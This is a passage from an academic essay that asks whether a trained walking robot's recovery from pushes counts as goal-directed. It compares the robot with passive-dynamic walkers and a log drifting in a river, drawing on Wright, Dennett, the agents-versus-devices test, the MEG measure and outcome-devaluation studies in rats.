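Each step lowers the hub by 11 cm, which adds a fixed amount of energy. The wheel then loses half its kinetic energy when the next spoke lands. The gain and loss balance at 1.50 m/s, so a faster wheel slows down and a slower one speeds up. The table gives the speed in m/s for two starts.

| Spokes landed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
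| Too fast at first | 2.25 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| Too slow at first | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.48 |

Below about 0.76 m/s, the wheel can't get over the next spoke, so it rocks back and stops. Like a legged robot, it has two attractors, one for forward motion and one for rest. The slope serves as the command, since steepening it to 11.5 degrees raises the steady speed to 1.73 m/s.

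*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) showed that a machine with legs can do the same. McGeer's test machine had stiff legs and curved feet. Gravity alone drove and steadied its walk, although small motors lifted each foot clear of the ground as it swung forward. On a 2.5% slope it walked at 0.46 m/s. He started it by hand many times, and after a few steps it settled into the gait for that slope. By his calculations, an error in speed shrinks by 30% with every step. At about 0.63 seconds a step, that is a time constant of 1.8 seconds, longer than the half second in the simplified velocity model but of a similar order. As a mismatch between step length and speed dies away, the steps alternate between too long and too short. McGeer describes this as "an oscillatory attempt to match step length with forward speed", although nothing in the machine compares the two.

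Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001), in *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees*, describe a later, more humanlike walker with swinging arms and no motors. It is 85 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. It walks down a 3.1-degree slope at about 0.51 m/s and uses 1.3 watts of power from its descent.

Passive walkers cope only with mild disturbances. McGeer calculated that many fall if their starting speed is off by more than a few percent. A typical one survives horizontal pushes up to about a quarter as strong as the push that would topple the same machine standing with its legs locked. (Above that limit, as pushes get stronger, the machine alternates between surviving and falling.) Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005) found in *How to Keep From Falling Forward* that the simplest model of a passive walker is stable but handles only very small disturbances. *Passive dynamic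 walking model with upper body*, by Wisse, Schwab and van der Helm, reports that a model with a trunk did better, tolerating disturbances of 8% of its initial conditions.

A trained policy can usually recover from stronger pushes than these, at least in simulation. This is a large practical advantage, but it doesn't settle whether the policy has a goal, because a marble in a deep bowl recovers from harder knocks than either of them.

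### Energy, programs and distance from equilibrium

The source of a passive walker's energy seems a poor test of whether it has a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow required a purposeful object to supply its own energy, which would rule out a passive walker because its energy comes from the slope. But small motors can replace the slope, as in the three robots that Collins, Ruina and colleagues present in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*, which walk on level ground. These robots also have some control, though less than other powered robots, so they don't isolate the effect of the energy source. McGeer mentions a cleaner case, a four-legged toy that walks across a level surface while a dangling weight pulls it along. The toy supplies its own energy only if the weight counts as part of it, and it would be strange if the existence of a goal depended on that choice.

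According to Lee and McShea, the biologist Ernst Mayr called a system *teleonomic* if an internal program keeps it heading for an end, and *teleomatic* if it reaches its end through natural laws alone, as a ball in a bowl does. This distinction seems to classify walking robots as expected, since a policy is a program stored on a computer and a passive walker contains no program. It also agrees with Nagel's view that the ball lacks an inner mechanism whose parts respond to each other.

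The trouble is that a program can be very simple. Mayr suggested that the weight inside a loaded die might be the simplest one. Collins and colleagues gave their two-legged walker feet with curved rails, which make the body lean left and right at the right moments as each foot rolls forward. If a weight in a die is a program, those rails surely are. If only stored instructions count, the passive walker is excluded, but the replayed gait is included, at least if it regains its speed after a mild push. The replayed gait has a program in the most literal sense, a list of joint targets, but it doesn't use its speed to choose among them.

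Heylighen requires a goal to be an attractor far from equilibrium, in the physicist's sense of a state that lasts only while energy flows through the system. This excludes the marble, which can lie at the bottom of its bowl forever without energy. It probably excludes the log too, because a log that drifts with the current is at rest relative to the water. A walking robot satisfies the condition because its steady stride ends when the battery runs out. So does the two-legged passive walker, whose stride lasts only while the slope supplies its 1.3 watts. The condition therefore places both the trained robot and the passive walker among goal-directed systems.

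### Behaviour that exists because of its effects

In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), the philosopher Larry Wright argued that a system does something for the sake of a result if the behaviour tends to bring about that result *and* occurs because it tends to do so. Although a marble's rolling takes it to the bottom of the bowl, it fails the second condition, because the marble would roll the same way down a slope with no resting point.

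Reinforcement learning seems to supply the history that Wright requires. During training, some responses to a push tended to bring the robot back to the commanded speed, which earned more reward, so the algorithm made those responses more likely. The frozen policy produces them now because they had that effect. Training usually takes place in simulation, and engineers then copy the weights to the physical robot, so that robot may never have learned anything itself. But its weights still have the values they do because of the effects those responses had in training.

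This training history can also help to separate speed from balance as goals. A policy trained with the same pushes and the same penalty for falling, but no reward for speed, would probably still take a long step after a shove, in which case the step is for balance. But nothing in that training would teach the robot to walk on at 1 m/s. History is less helpful where two results always occurred together. If every robot in training weighed 50 kg, any response that restored the speed also restored the momentum, even though the reward formula contains velocity.

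Some passive walkers have such a history too. Collins and colleagues shaped their machine by trial and error, with little calculation. An early version got down the full five-metre ramp only twice, and it turned too much as its legs swung. They added arms that swing the opposite way and kept them because they reduced the turning. The arms are there because of what they do, much like a policy's trained responses. Wright's account excludes the marble and a log that fell into the river by chance, but it less easily excludes a machine that people have improved step by step.

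Wright's account also has an awkward consequence for copies without a history. In the simplified velocity model, the whole controller is the number k. Training might arrive at k = 100 by trial and error. An engineer might calculate it, in which case the behaviour still occurs because of its expected effect. Or someone might choose it by rolling dice. All three robots would recover from every push in exactly the same way, so no experiment on the running robots could tell them apart, yet on Wright's account the third doesn't recover for the sake of its speed.

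Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, notes that accounts in the tradition of Nagel instead treat goal-directedness as something a system has now because of how its parts are organized, so a machine that came together by accident could have a goal. The goal also need not match the designer's intentions. Tugby repeats Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon whose organization directs it at innocent people although its designer did not intend this. To predict what a robot will do after the next push, one needs to know only its present organization, while the history Wright appeals to explains why it has that organization.

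### Good for whom?

Bedau himself argues that a marble has no goal because its return to the bottom does nobody any good. A woodpecker, by contrast, benefits from finding grubs, and the people who run a steam engine benefit from its governor. He tests this by imagining cases where a marble and bowl move as before but are useful. In one, they serve as an animal's organ of balance, and in another, a surveyor uses them to check whether a surface is steady. In both cases, the marble has a function and belongs to a larger system that has goals.

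Something is good for a being, in Bedau's sense, if it promotes interests that the being has regardless of what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant, for example. A steady flow of water also keeps the whirlpool in a draining bathtub going, but the water isn't good *for* the whirlpool, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off. Bedau thinks science can find out what makes a plant flourish, so his account doesn't need moral values. But he does give up the aim of describing goals purely in terms of causes and quantities.

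On this view, the robot's recovery benefits whoever is waiting for it to arrive, but not the robot, unless it has interests of its own. Staying upright protects the robot's parts, but that isn't enough to count as a benefit to the robot. If it were, water would benefit the whirlpool it sustains. Without interests of its own, the robot resembles Watt's governor, which contributes to the goals of the people who use it.

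The log can have the same status. Loggers used to float timber down rivers to sawmills, and a log that returned to the current's speed after hitting a rock was useful to them. Bedau would accept this, because he holds that the same motion can belong to a goal-directed system in one case and not in another. But this means his account distinguishes the robot from a drifting log only by how people use them. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient, and he allows that a suitable person's belief in the benefit, or intention to produce it, may be enough. Without that allowance, a robot that kept walking in an abandoned warehouse would no longer have a goal, because nobody would benefit from its walking.

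### Serving a purpose and having one

Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one separates such a robot from an animal more directly. He based the distinction on metabolism. An organism has to keep taking in and transforming matter to exist, so its existence depends on what it does. A machine continues to exist when it is switched off. A walking robot has to recover from pushes to stay upright, but its existence doesn't depend on recovering. If it falls, it may be damaged, but a technician can repair it.

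In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) give a recent version of this idea, one of several that biologists and philosophers call organizational accounts. They consider persistence and return to an attractor too permissive as criteria, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour. A cell differs from a thermostat in where its standard for success comes from. A user or designer decides what a thermostat is for, whereas a cell's parts produce and maintain one another, and success is whatever keeps this organization going.

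A walking policy fails this requirement because it doesn't build or repair the motors, the battery or the network, and the operator sets the speed. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the origin of purposes as one dimension among several, not as a test that can separate every organism from every machine by itself.

Hunger strikes also pose a difficulty for the account, because a hunger striker is clearly pursuing a goal that works against the body's maintenance. A defender of the account can answer that only a being that maintains itself can have goals, even though not every goal has to serve that maintenance. That may be true of the organisms we know, but it only makes self-maintenance a precondition for having goals. It doesn't settle which of a being's movements are aimed at something, which is the question about the recovering robot.

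### Robots that nobody pushes

Tugby again considers what a system is like at present, but describes it by what it *would* do. A robot that is never disturbed presumably has the same goal as one that recovers every day, and it is natural to say that the undisturbed robot would return to 1 m/s if someone shoved it. Tugby shows that such "if" statements run into problems that philosophers already know from *dispositions*, properties such as being fragile or soluble.

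Suppose the robot has a safety switch that cuts the motors as soon as it detects a shove. The robot would not return to 1 m/s, even though it was able to just before the shove. The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a similar example of a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever anything touches the wire. The test could require that the robot stay unchanged throughout, but a patch of ice could still prevent the recovery without changing anything inside the robot. A robot could also return to 1 m/s for reasons other than its policy, for example if a technician runs alongside and pushes it back to that speed whenever it slows down.

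The list of possible obstacles is endless, and defining an obstacle as anything that prevents recovery means only that the robot would recover unless something stopped it. Tugby therefore suggests that goal-directedness may be a real disposition of the system, which some philosophers call a power, and that the "if" statements follow from it. This accounts well for failure, because a system can have a power it never exercises. If the robot's feedback arrives a second late because of a slow radio link to an outside computer, its swings keep growing, but one can say that the link hides a power to recover. If the same delay is part of the robot's own circuits, the robot lacks the power. Tugby is less sure about impossible goals, such as a command to walk at 10 m/s given to a robot that can reach only 3 m/s.

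The proposal does little to solve the equilibrium problem, because the marble also has a disposition to return to the bottom of its bowl. Tugby would reserve goals for complex systems whose powers are plastic and persistent, but admits that one would still have to say how plastic and how persistent. If the threshold were low, nearly every disposition would be a goal.

### Degrees

Dispositions come in degrees, as when one glass is more fragile than another, and Tugby thinks goals may well do so too. This is also the best reply that defenders of persistence and plasticity have. Lee and McShea argue that philosophers were wrong to treat goal-directedness as something a system either has or lacks. If it comes in degrees and has several partly independent components, we no longer have to exclude the marble, which just has very little of it. Cool and colleagues likewise describe a spectrum of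 agency, on which a system's place depends on how competently it forms and pursues goals, not on what it is made of.

Bedau disagrees. He thinks the difference is one of kind, so adding magnets and balloons to a pendulum never brings it closer to having a goal. His examples do show that complexity alone isn't enough, but random additions are a poor test of whether the right structure would be. Most ways of adding parts to a pendulum don't make it a clock either, though the right parts would.

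The reply in terms of degree has a more practical problem, which is that existing measures don't put the marble and the log near the bottom of the scale, where they have to be. Measured against chance, the log outscored the person searching for heat on both persistence and plasticity. Adding the size of the pushes a system survives wouldn't help, because the log can return to the river's speed after a shove of any strength. A better scale would probably have to include how many different responses a system has and what determines which one it uses. The log would rank low on that scale, because drag is its only response.

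## Asking whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than a rule

You can predict how a log will move in a river from the speed of the water and the strength of the drag. Adding that the log "wants" to keep up with the river doesn't improve the prediction. For a machine with thousands of different responses, talking about goals may make prediction easier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them reliably predicts what it does.

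### Three stances toward a robot

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what a thing is made of. A cook uses a modest version of it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. For the walking robot, it would mean calculating the effect of a shove from the masses, the motors and the state of every circuit.

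The *design stance* ignores a thing's physical details and assumes that it will work as designed. Most people can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the method fails and one has to go back to physics. Someone who knows only that engineers trained the robot to track a velocity can use the design stance to predict that it will return to that velocity after a shove.

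The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires according to those beliefs. A robot that wants to walk at 1 m/s and believes it is moving at 2 m/s should brake. The stance also covers false beliefs. If a robot's velocity reading is 0.3 m/s too high, it believes it has reached 1 m/s when it is moving at 0.7 m/s, so it should stay at that speed. The simplified velocity model gives the same prediction without using beliefs.

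Dennett applies the strategy very widely. On his description, a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough, and a clam keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed. He also describes an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to ground. Dennett counts any system that the strategy predicts reliably and in many situations as a believer in the fullest sense.

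That seems to include the log again. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a stricter wording of Dennett's, which describes computers whose behaviour is "most efficiently predicted" from the intentional stance. This excludes the log and the marble, because physics predicts them at least as efficiently. It is less clear whether it excludes the thermostat.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a reason to distinguish animals from thermostats. An animal looks for food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. Only the goal unites these ways, since they are unlikely to share any physiological feature that the animal's other behaviour lacks. A thermostat closes one switch by one mechanism, so a mechanical description is enough to unite its behaviour.

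The robot does better on this test than the thermostat. Pressing on the toes, bending the trunk and taking a long step are physically quite different, but each reduces the velocity error or prevents a fall. A single network produces all of them, but it also produces every ordinary step, so citing the network doesn't distinguish the recoveries from ordinary walking.

### Shorter than a list of dots

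Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses six printed frames of 900 dots each to answer the suspicion that goals exist only in observers' heads if observers attribute them because they help with prediction. The same program made all six frames, printing ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on to form vertical bars, but with different amounts of random error. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can briefly describe the bars and list the nine exceptions, which take ten bits each, or 90 in total. In the noisiest frame, the errors have destroyed the bars, so this method saves nothing.

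Dennett concludes that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone can find that description. A creature with different senses might notice real patterns that we miss.

The robot's recovery from a push can easily be described more briefly than by listing the raw data. Two seconds of speed readings, taken fifty times a second, make a hundred numbers, while "returns to 1 m/s with a time constant of half a second", plus a few small corrections, is much shorter. In a passage of *True Believers* that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes patterns in human affairs as "absorbing physical perturbations", which is almost literally what the robot does.

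But the log's return to the speed of the river is also a real pattern. Compression shows that a pattern exists, but not whether a rule or a goal describes it better. To settle that, one has to compare the two.

### Devices and agents on a grid

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and considers two hypotheses. The first is that the system is a *device*, whose next output is determined directly from its inputs and past outputs by some rule. The second is that it is an *agent*, which has a goal, written as a utility function, and mostly chooses the best available action for reaching it.

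The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal to consider, so each hypothesis is a weighted mixture:

M_d = sum over rules of (weight of the rule × probability it gives to the observed outputs)

M_g = sum over goals of (weight of the goal × probability it gives to the observed outputs)

If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that the experimenter moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move using only the last move and what is directly in front of the triangle, which is a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. In a new situation, the mixture of rules gives each move a probability of 1/4. After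 ten visits that all led to the same move, it gives that move a probability of 11/14. There are only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and the calculation allows for an unknown rate of mistakes.

The odds below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report.

| Path of the triangle | Odds |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Over 200 million to one for a device |
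| Turns whenever it faces a wall | Over 30 million to one for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to one for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | About 100,000 to one for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | About 12 to one for a device |

(The published figures for the wall-follower disagree with each other, and the entry uses the less extreme one.)

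The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct trip to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so simple reactions are unlikely to get there, even by a path with many wrong turns. In the random case neither hypothesis predicts well, and the modest odds in favour of the rules mean only that they predicted slightly less badly.

The wall-follower may seem to want to avoid walls, but Orseau and colleagues think this impression fades once someone states the rule "turn right at a wall". Avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, though, so that description was never tested.

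Another path shows how much the list of goals matters. The triangle heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to a different one. Given these moves, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent if it may occasionally switch.

### Adding one more rule

The odds get so large because small advantages multiply. Suppose someone records 100 actions, and the goals predict each one with probability 0.6, while the rules predict each with probability 0.5. The odds for "agent" are then (0.6/0.5)^100, or about 80 million to one.

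If an observer using a thousand equally weighted rules replaces one with a rule that also gives each action a probability of 0.6, the odds for a goal drop to about a thousand to one and stay there however long the recording gets. If the new rule instead gives each action 0.7, the odds become about 5,000 to one for "device". The original odds of 80 million to one were mostly due to a poor selection of rules.

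Orseau and colleagues also consider admitting every rule that a computer could follow, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of the program's length. But a program that contains a goal, a model of the surroundings and a search for the best action, such as a robot's planning controller, is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. The agent hypothesis can therefore never have an advantage over the rule hypothesis greater than the number of bits needed to write down the search.

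One solution is to also penalize rules for computing time, which counts heavily against any rule that runs a search. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for its search, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalizing goals more too, for example by doubling the penalty for their length. That is reasonable, but the verdict then depends partly on the size of a penalty that someone has to choose.

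### Speed, footholds and knee angles

Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting".

The same applies to the simplified velocity model. The fixed rule and the planner's goal of keeping both the error and the force small predict the same recovery from every push, so no push can be evidence for one over the other. Each takes one number to write down, but if the goal takes three more bits, the odds are eight to one for the rule, however many pushes are tested.

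A trained policy, by contrast, takes far more bits to describe by its mechanism than by its goal. A network with 48 inputs, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and twelve outputs has about 190,000 weights. At 16 bits each, that is 3 million bits, while the goal "keep the commanded velocity and don't fall" fits in one line. Orseau and colleagues make this point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose policy network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a list of arbitrary-looking weights, but the goal of winning is very simple to state. So the frozen walking policy doesn't need to plan ahead to count as an agent by this measure.

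A short goal may not predict much. You can't predict a chess opponent's next move just from knowing that they want to win, and Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only about nine in ten legal moves. Similarly, the goal "keep 1 m/s" predicts the robot's speed two seconds after a shove but not the angle of its left knee, because many combinations of joint angles give the same speed.

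A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Divide the range of each joint target into ten equal parts, and suppose that the goal narrows each of twelve targets down to three parts, while the weights predict the exact one. At every step the weights then save 12 × log₂3, or 19 bits. At fifty steps a second, they make up for their own 3 million bits in a little under an hour of walking. (This treats successive targets as independent, which flatters the weights.)

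For speed, suppose that predictions from the goal give an 80% probability to the right 0.1 m/s interval once every 0.8-second stride, and that predictions from the weights, run in a perfect simulator, are always right. Using the weights then saves only 0.32 bits per stride, so it takes almost three months to save as many bits as it takes to describe them. Someone predicting the robot's speed can therefore go on calling it an agent long after someone predicting its knee angles should have started calling it a device.

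Even so, comparing the goal with the weights isn't quite fair if one only wants to predict speed. The simplified velocity model also predicts speed and is as short as the goal, which makes the robot a borderline case again. The goal seems most likely to do better than rules at an intermediate level of detail. The rule for speed doesn't predict where the foot will land or when the trunk will bend, and each of those needs its own rule. An observer who already knows the robot's physics can work out a good deal of all this from the single goal of keeping the speed without falling.

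### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they score a system against one particular goal instead of estimating the probability that it is an agent. They call a policy goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that one can predict its actions by supposing that it optimizes that function.

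Real agents are rarely perfect, so the measure has to allow for different levels of competence. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. In the standard setting of reinforcement learning, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the real one best:

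MEG = maximum over β of the average of [log(predicted probability of the action) − log(1 / number of possible actions)], added up over all decisions

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

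For a walking robot, the command has to be part of the goal. Suppose an operator commands 0.5 m/s and 1 m/s equally often, and the robot has one gait for each speed and always picks the one that matches. The robot uses each gait half the time, so a utility function that depends only on speed can't predict the choice, and the score is zero. If the utility depends on whether the speed matches the command, the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about any system that takes an instruction as input.

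The experiments used a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell toward zero as the policy became more random. It also fell as the target area grew, because more policies then did well and success was weaker evidence of optimization. A robot on flat ground has a very large target area in this sense, since many gaits keep it at 1 m/s.

Computing the score for such a robot would take several things:

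- A simulator. A recording of the robot is not enough, because the method has to run other policies in the same surroundings. Legged-robot researchers already have simulators for training.
- A decision about how finely to divide the joint targets. The formula assumes a finite number of actions. With ten intervals for each of twelve joints, the maximum score per step is 12 × ln 10, or 27.6. With a hundred intervals it is 55.3, so scores are comparable only if the intervals match.
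- Reference policies at many levels of competence. On a small grid one can calculate them exactly. For a humanoid, one would have to train them, and they would only be approximate.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that calculating the score may be intractable for large problems, and that the choice of variables can make it meaningless. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so a goal defined as the robot's exact joint targets fits any robot perfectly, including one that falls over.

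Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, draw many reward functions at random instead of choosing one goal. They work out a good policy for each, then ask how much more likely a given policy is to come from this process than from picking actions at random. They estimate this with a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that the policy was optimized for some reward function, the score is p/(1 − p).

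In artificial environments with ten states, optimized policies stayed put less often than others, and this was the most useful clue for telling them apart. Tests in a simulated taxi game were inconclusive. Xu and Rivera altered some taxi policies so that they got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated them about as goal-directed as before. The method would need a large collection of trained policies to be applied to walking robots, and it might mainly detect how smoothly trained networks move.

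Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) made a more recent proposal for language models. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes it as first measuring a system's capabilities, then comparing its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow. This would help in judging a robot that can reach only 3 m/s, which should get full marks for walking at that speed when the operator commands 10 m/s.

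### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine the mouse in a grid without cheese, where every path is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. The robot would be in the same position if it hung from a crane with its legs kicking, because nothing it did could change its speed. MEG gives a score of zero in such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour gets zero, so the score doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

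Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument concerns how precisely to state a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go if it could only eat the cheese later? The robot's goal might be exactly 1 m/s, anything between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s, or an average of 1 m/s over each stride. Each choice gives a different score, and they see no general way to pick the right one. They conclude that a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

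They also doubt that looking inside a system helps. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance.

Dennett can accept much of this. He holds that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" but that one can detect it only by using the predictive strategy. In *Real Patterns* he distinguishes this mild realism from Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. Once two observers agree to predict a robot's speed to within 0.1 m/s, they can check which description is shorter, and the answer doesn't depend on either of them. If they choose different levels of precision, they may find different patterns, and both can be real.

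Some of the choices are also testable. For example, adding a 10 kg load can help show whether the robot keeps its speed or its momentum, because keeping the same momentum with more mass means moving more slowly. The failed classifier doesn't count against Dennett's view, because he looks for the pattern in behaviour. Two networks trained on different tasks can produce different outputs even when a classifier can't distinguish their weights.

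I think the argument succeeds against the idea that a robot has a single score regardless of what anyone wants to predict. It is much weaker against comparisons with fixed variables, and Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. Dennett's side must accept that "does this robot have a goal?" has no answer until somebody says what the goal is supposed to predict.

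### Where the goal should mispredict

If we judge the intentional stance only by its predictions, it matters where those predictions fail. For a frozen policy, they are likely to fail in three places.

One case to test is a push stronger than any in training. If the robot's goal is to keep its speed, it should recover whenever its body is able to. Lee and colleagues compared four policies on a humanoid, and the best one survived most of the hard pushes, which shows that the body could do so. The worst policy nearly always fell, so the goal predicts its behaviour badly. A good policy should have a similar weakness somewhere beyond its training range. To find it, an experimenter could train a second policy with stronger pushes and look for those that only the second one survives.

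Another test is to give the robot a command outside its training range. Suppose training used commands of up to 1.5 m/s, the body can reach 3 m/s, and the operator asks for 2 m/s. If the robot has the goal of matching the commanded speed, it should walk at 2 m/s. The network never received that command in training, so it might reach 2 m/s, stay at 1.5 m/s or fall over. A command of 10 m/s is a worse test, because the body can't move that fast and failing to reach it is no evidence against the goal.

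A policy can have habits that its reward does not favour. Rudin and colleagues' robots, for example, tend to turn round rather than walk backwards. If both earn the same reward, a goal-based prediction gives each a probability of one half. A rule that the robot always turns round predicts every trial correctly, and after twenty trials the evidence favours the rule by about a million to one.

One can always make the goal fit the behaviour by adding that the robot prefers to walk forwards, or doesn't care about very hard pushes. But each addition makes the description longer, and after enough of them it is no shorter than a list of rules. At some point it is better to switch to another stance, as Dennett recommends for the clock full of helium.

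MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions might also separate true goals from spurious ones, since a true goal should still predict the behaviour, while a spurious one fits only the conditions in which someone measured it. Ordinary pushes at ordinary speeds are a poor test because the policy was trained on them. A more revealing test would change what recovery leads to, or whether recovering is still useful.

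## Testing whether the response depends on its outcome

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food raises the same question as the robot. The rat may press because it expects food, or because past rewards have made the sight of the lever trigger pressing. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the food loses its value to the rat or the lever stops delivering it. A rat that presses to get the food should then slow down, while a rat that presses by reflex should carry on, because a reflex responds to its stimulus regardless of the outcome.

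Psychologists and physiologists have run such tests on animals and people for decades. No one seems to have published a study using them on a walking robot recovering from a push, though some work from 2025 and 2026 comes close.

### Food that makes the rat ill

*Outcome devaluation* means making an outcome worthless after training and checking whether the behaviour that produced it declines. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) say that the earned food was sucrose pellets and that injections of lithium chloride made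 the rats ill. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

Every rat had developed an aversion to one of the foods, so neither the illness nor a general loss of appetite can explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The lever delivered no food during the test. If it had delivered sickening pellets, each press would have had an unpleasant result, and the rats could have learned during the test to press less, even if they had never expected a particular food. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that would have misled an experimenter this way. When presses delivered no food, rats with an aversion to it pressed as often as those without, although they visited the food tray less, which shows that the aversion had worked. Once presses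 delivered the food again, one group with the aversion pressed less.

In Balleine and colleagues' first experiment, sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sugar water. Half fell ill straight after the session, and half only after a six-hour delay, too late to put them off the drink. In a test without reward the next day, the first group performed less of the second action but no less of the first. When the sugar water was available again, they cut back on both. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again since their illness performed less of the first action even without reward. So even in rats, a change in an outcome's value doesn't automatically affect every action that leads to it.

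According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), the animal will press less only if it knows that pressing produces the food and uses the food's present value to decide whether to press.

### How much practice makes a habit?

The classic finding is that moderately trained rats pass this test, but heavily trained rats fail it because they keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Psychologists call such pressing a habit. Extensive practice alone doesn't show that a walking policy's recovery is a habit, even though the policy has practised recovering far more often than any rat has pressed a lever.

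That finding is now less certain, though. After 50 training sessions, and again after at least 100, rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had access to it. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found an effect of devaluation after 16 sessions, but not after two or eight, or after extended training. This suggests that the lack of an effect can also mean too little practice.

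The effect of practice has been hard to produce in people. In one of five attempts by de Wit and colleagues, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing the left or right foot pedal. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Pressing the pedal for that wrist was now pointless, but the group with more practice did not keep pressing it more than the other group did. The other four attempts, which used different tasks, also failed. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made responses feel more automatic to participants without making the responses less sensitive to a change in value.

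Some apparent habits may result from a weak manipulation. *The evaluation of devaluation*, which also found no effect of extra training, suggests that earlier participants kept responding because the procedure hadn't made the outcome worthless to them. An experimenter who edits a robot's cost function avoids this problem because he or she knows the new value exactly.

The other way to break the link is to stop the action from producing the outcome. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had practiced for three days reduced their key pressing as much as people who had practiced less.

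Whatever effect practice has in rats, the amount of training makes no difference to whether a frozen policy responds to a changed reward. It can't respond, because it has no input through which the reward could affect it.

### Resist or let go

In the knee-jerk type of reflex, only part of the response ignores its outcome. When something suddenly stretches an arm muscle, the muscle contracts after about 20 milliseconds, and a second contraction begins after 50 to 60. The fastest voluntary reactions start at 90 to 100 milliseconds, as *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions* explains, so both contractions come too early to count as voluntary.

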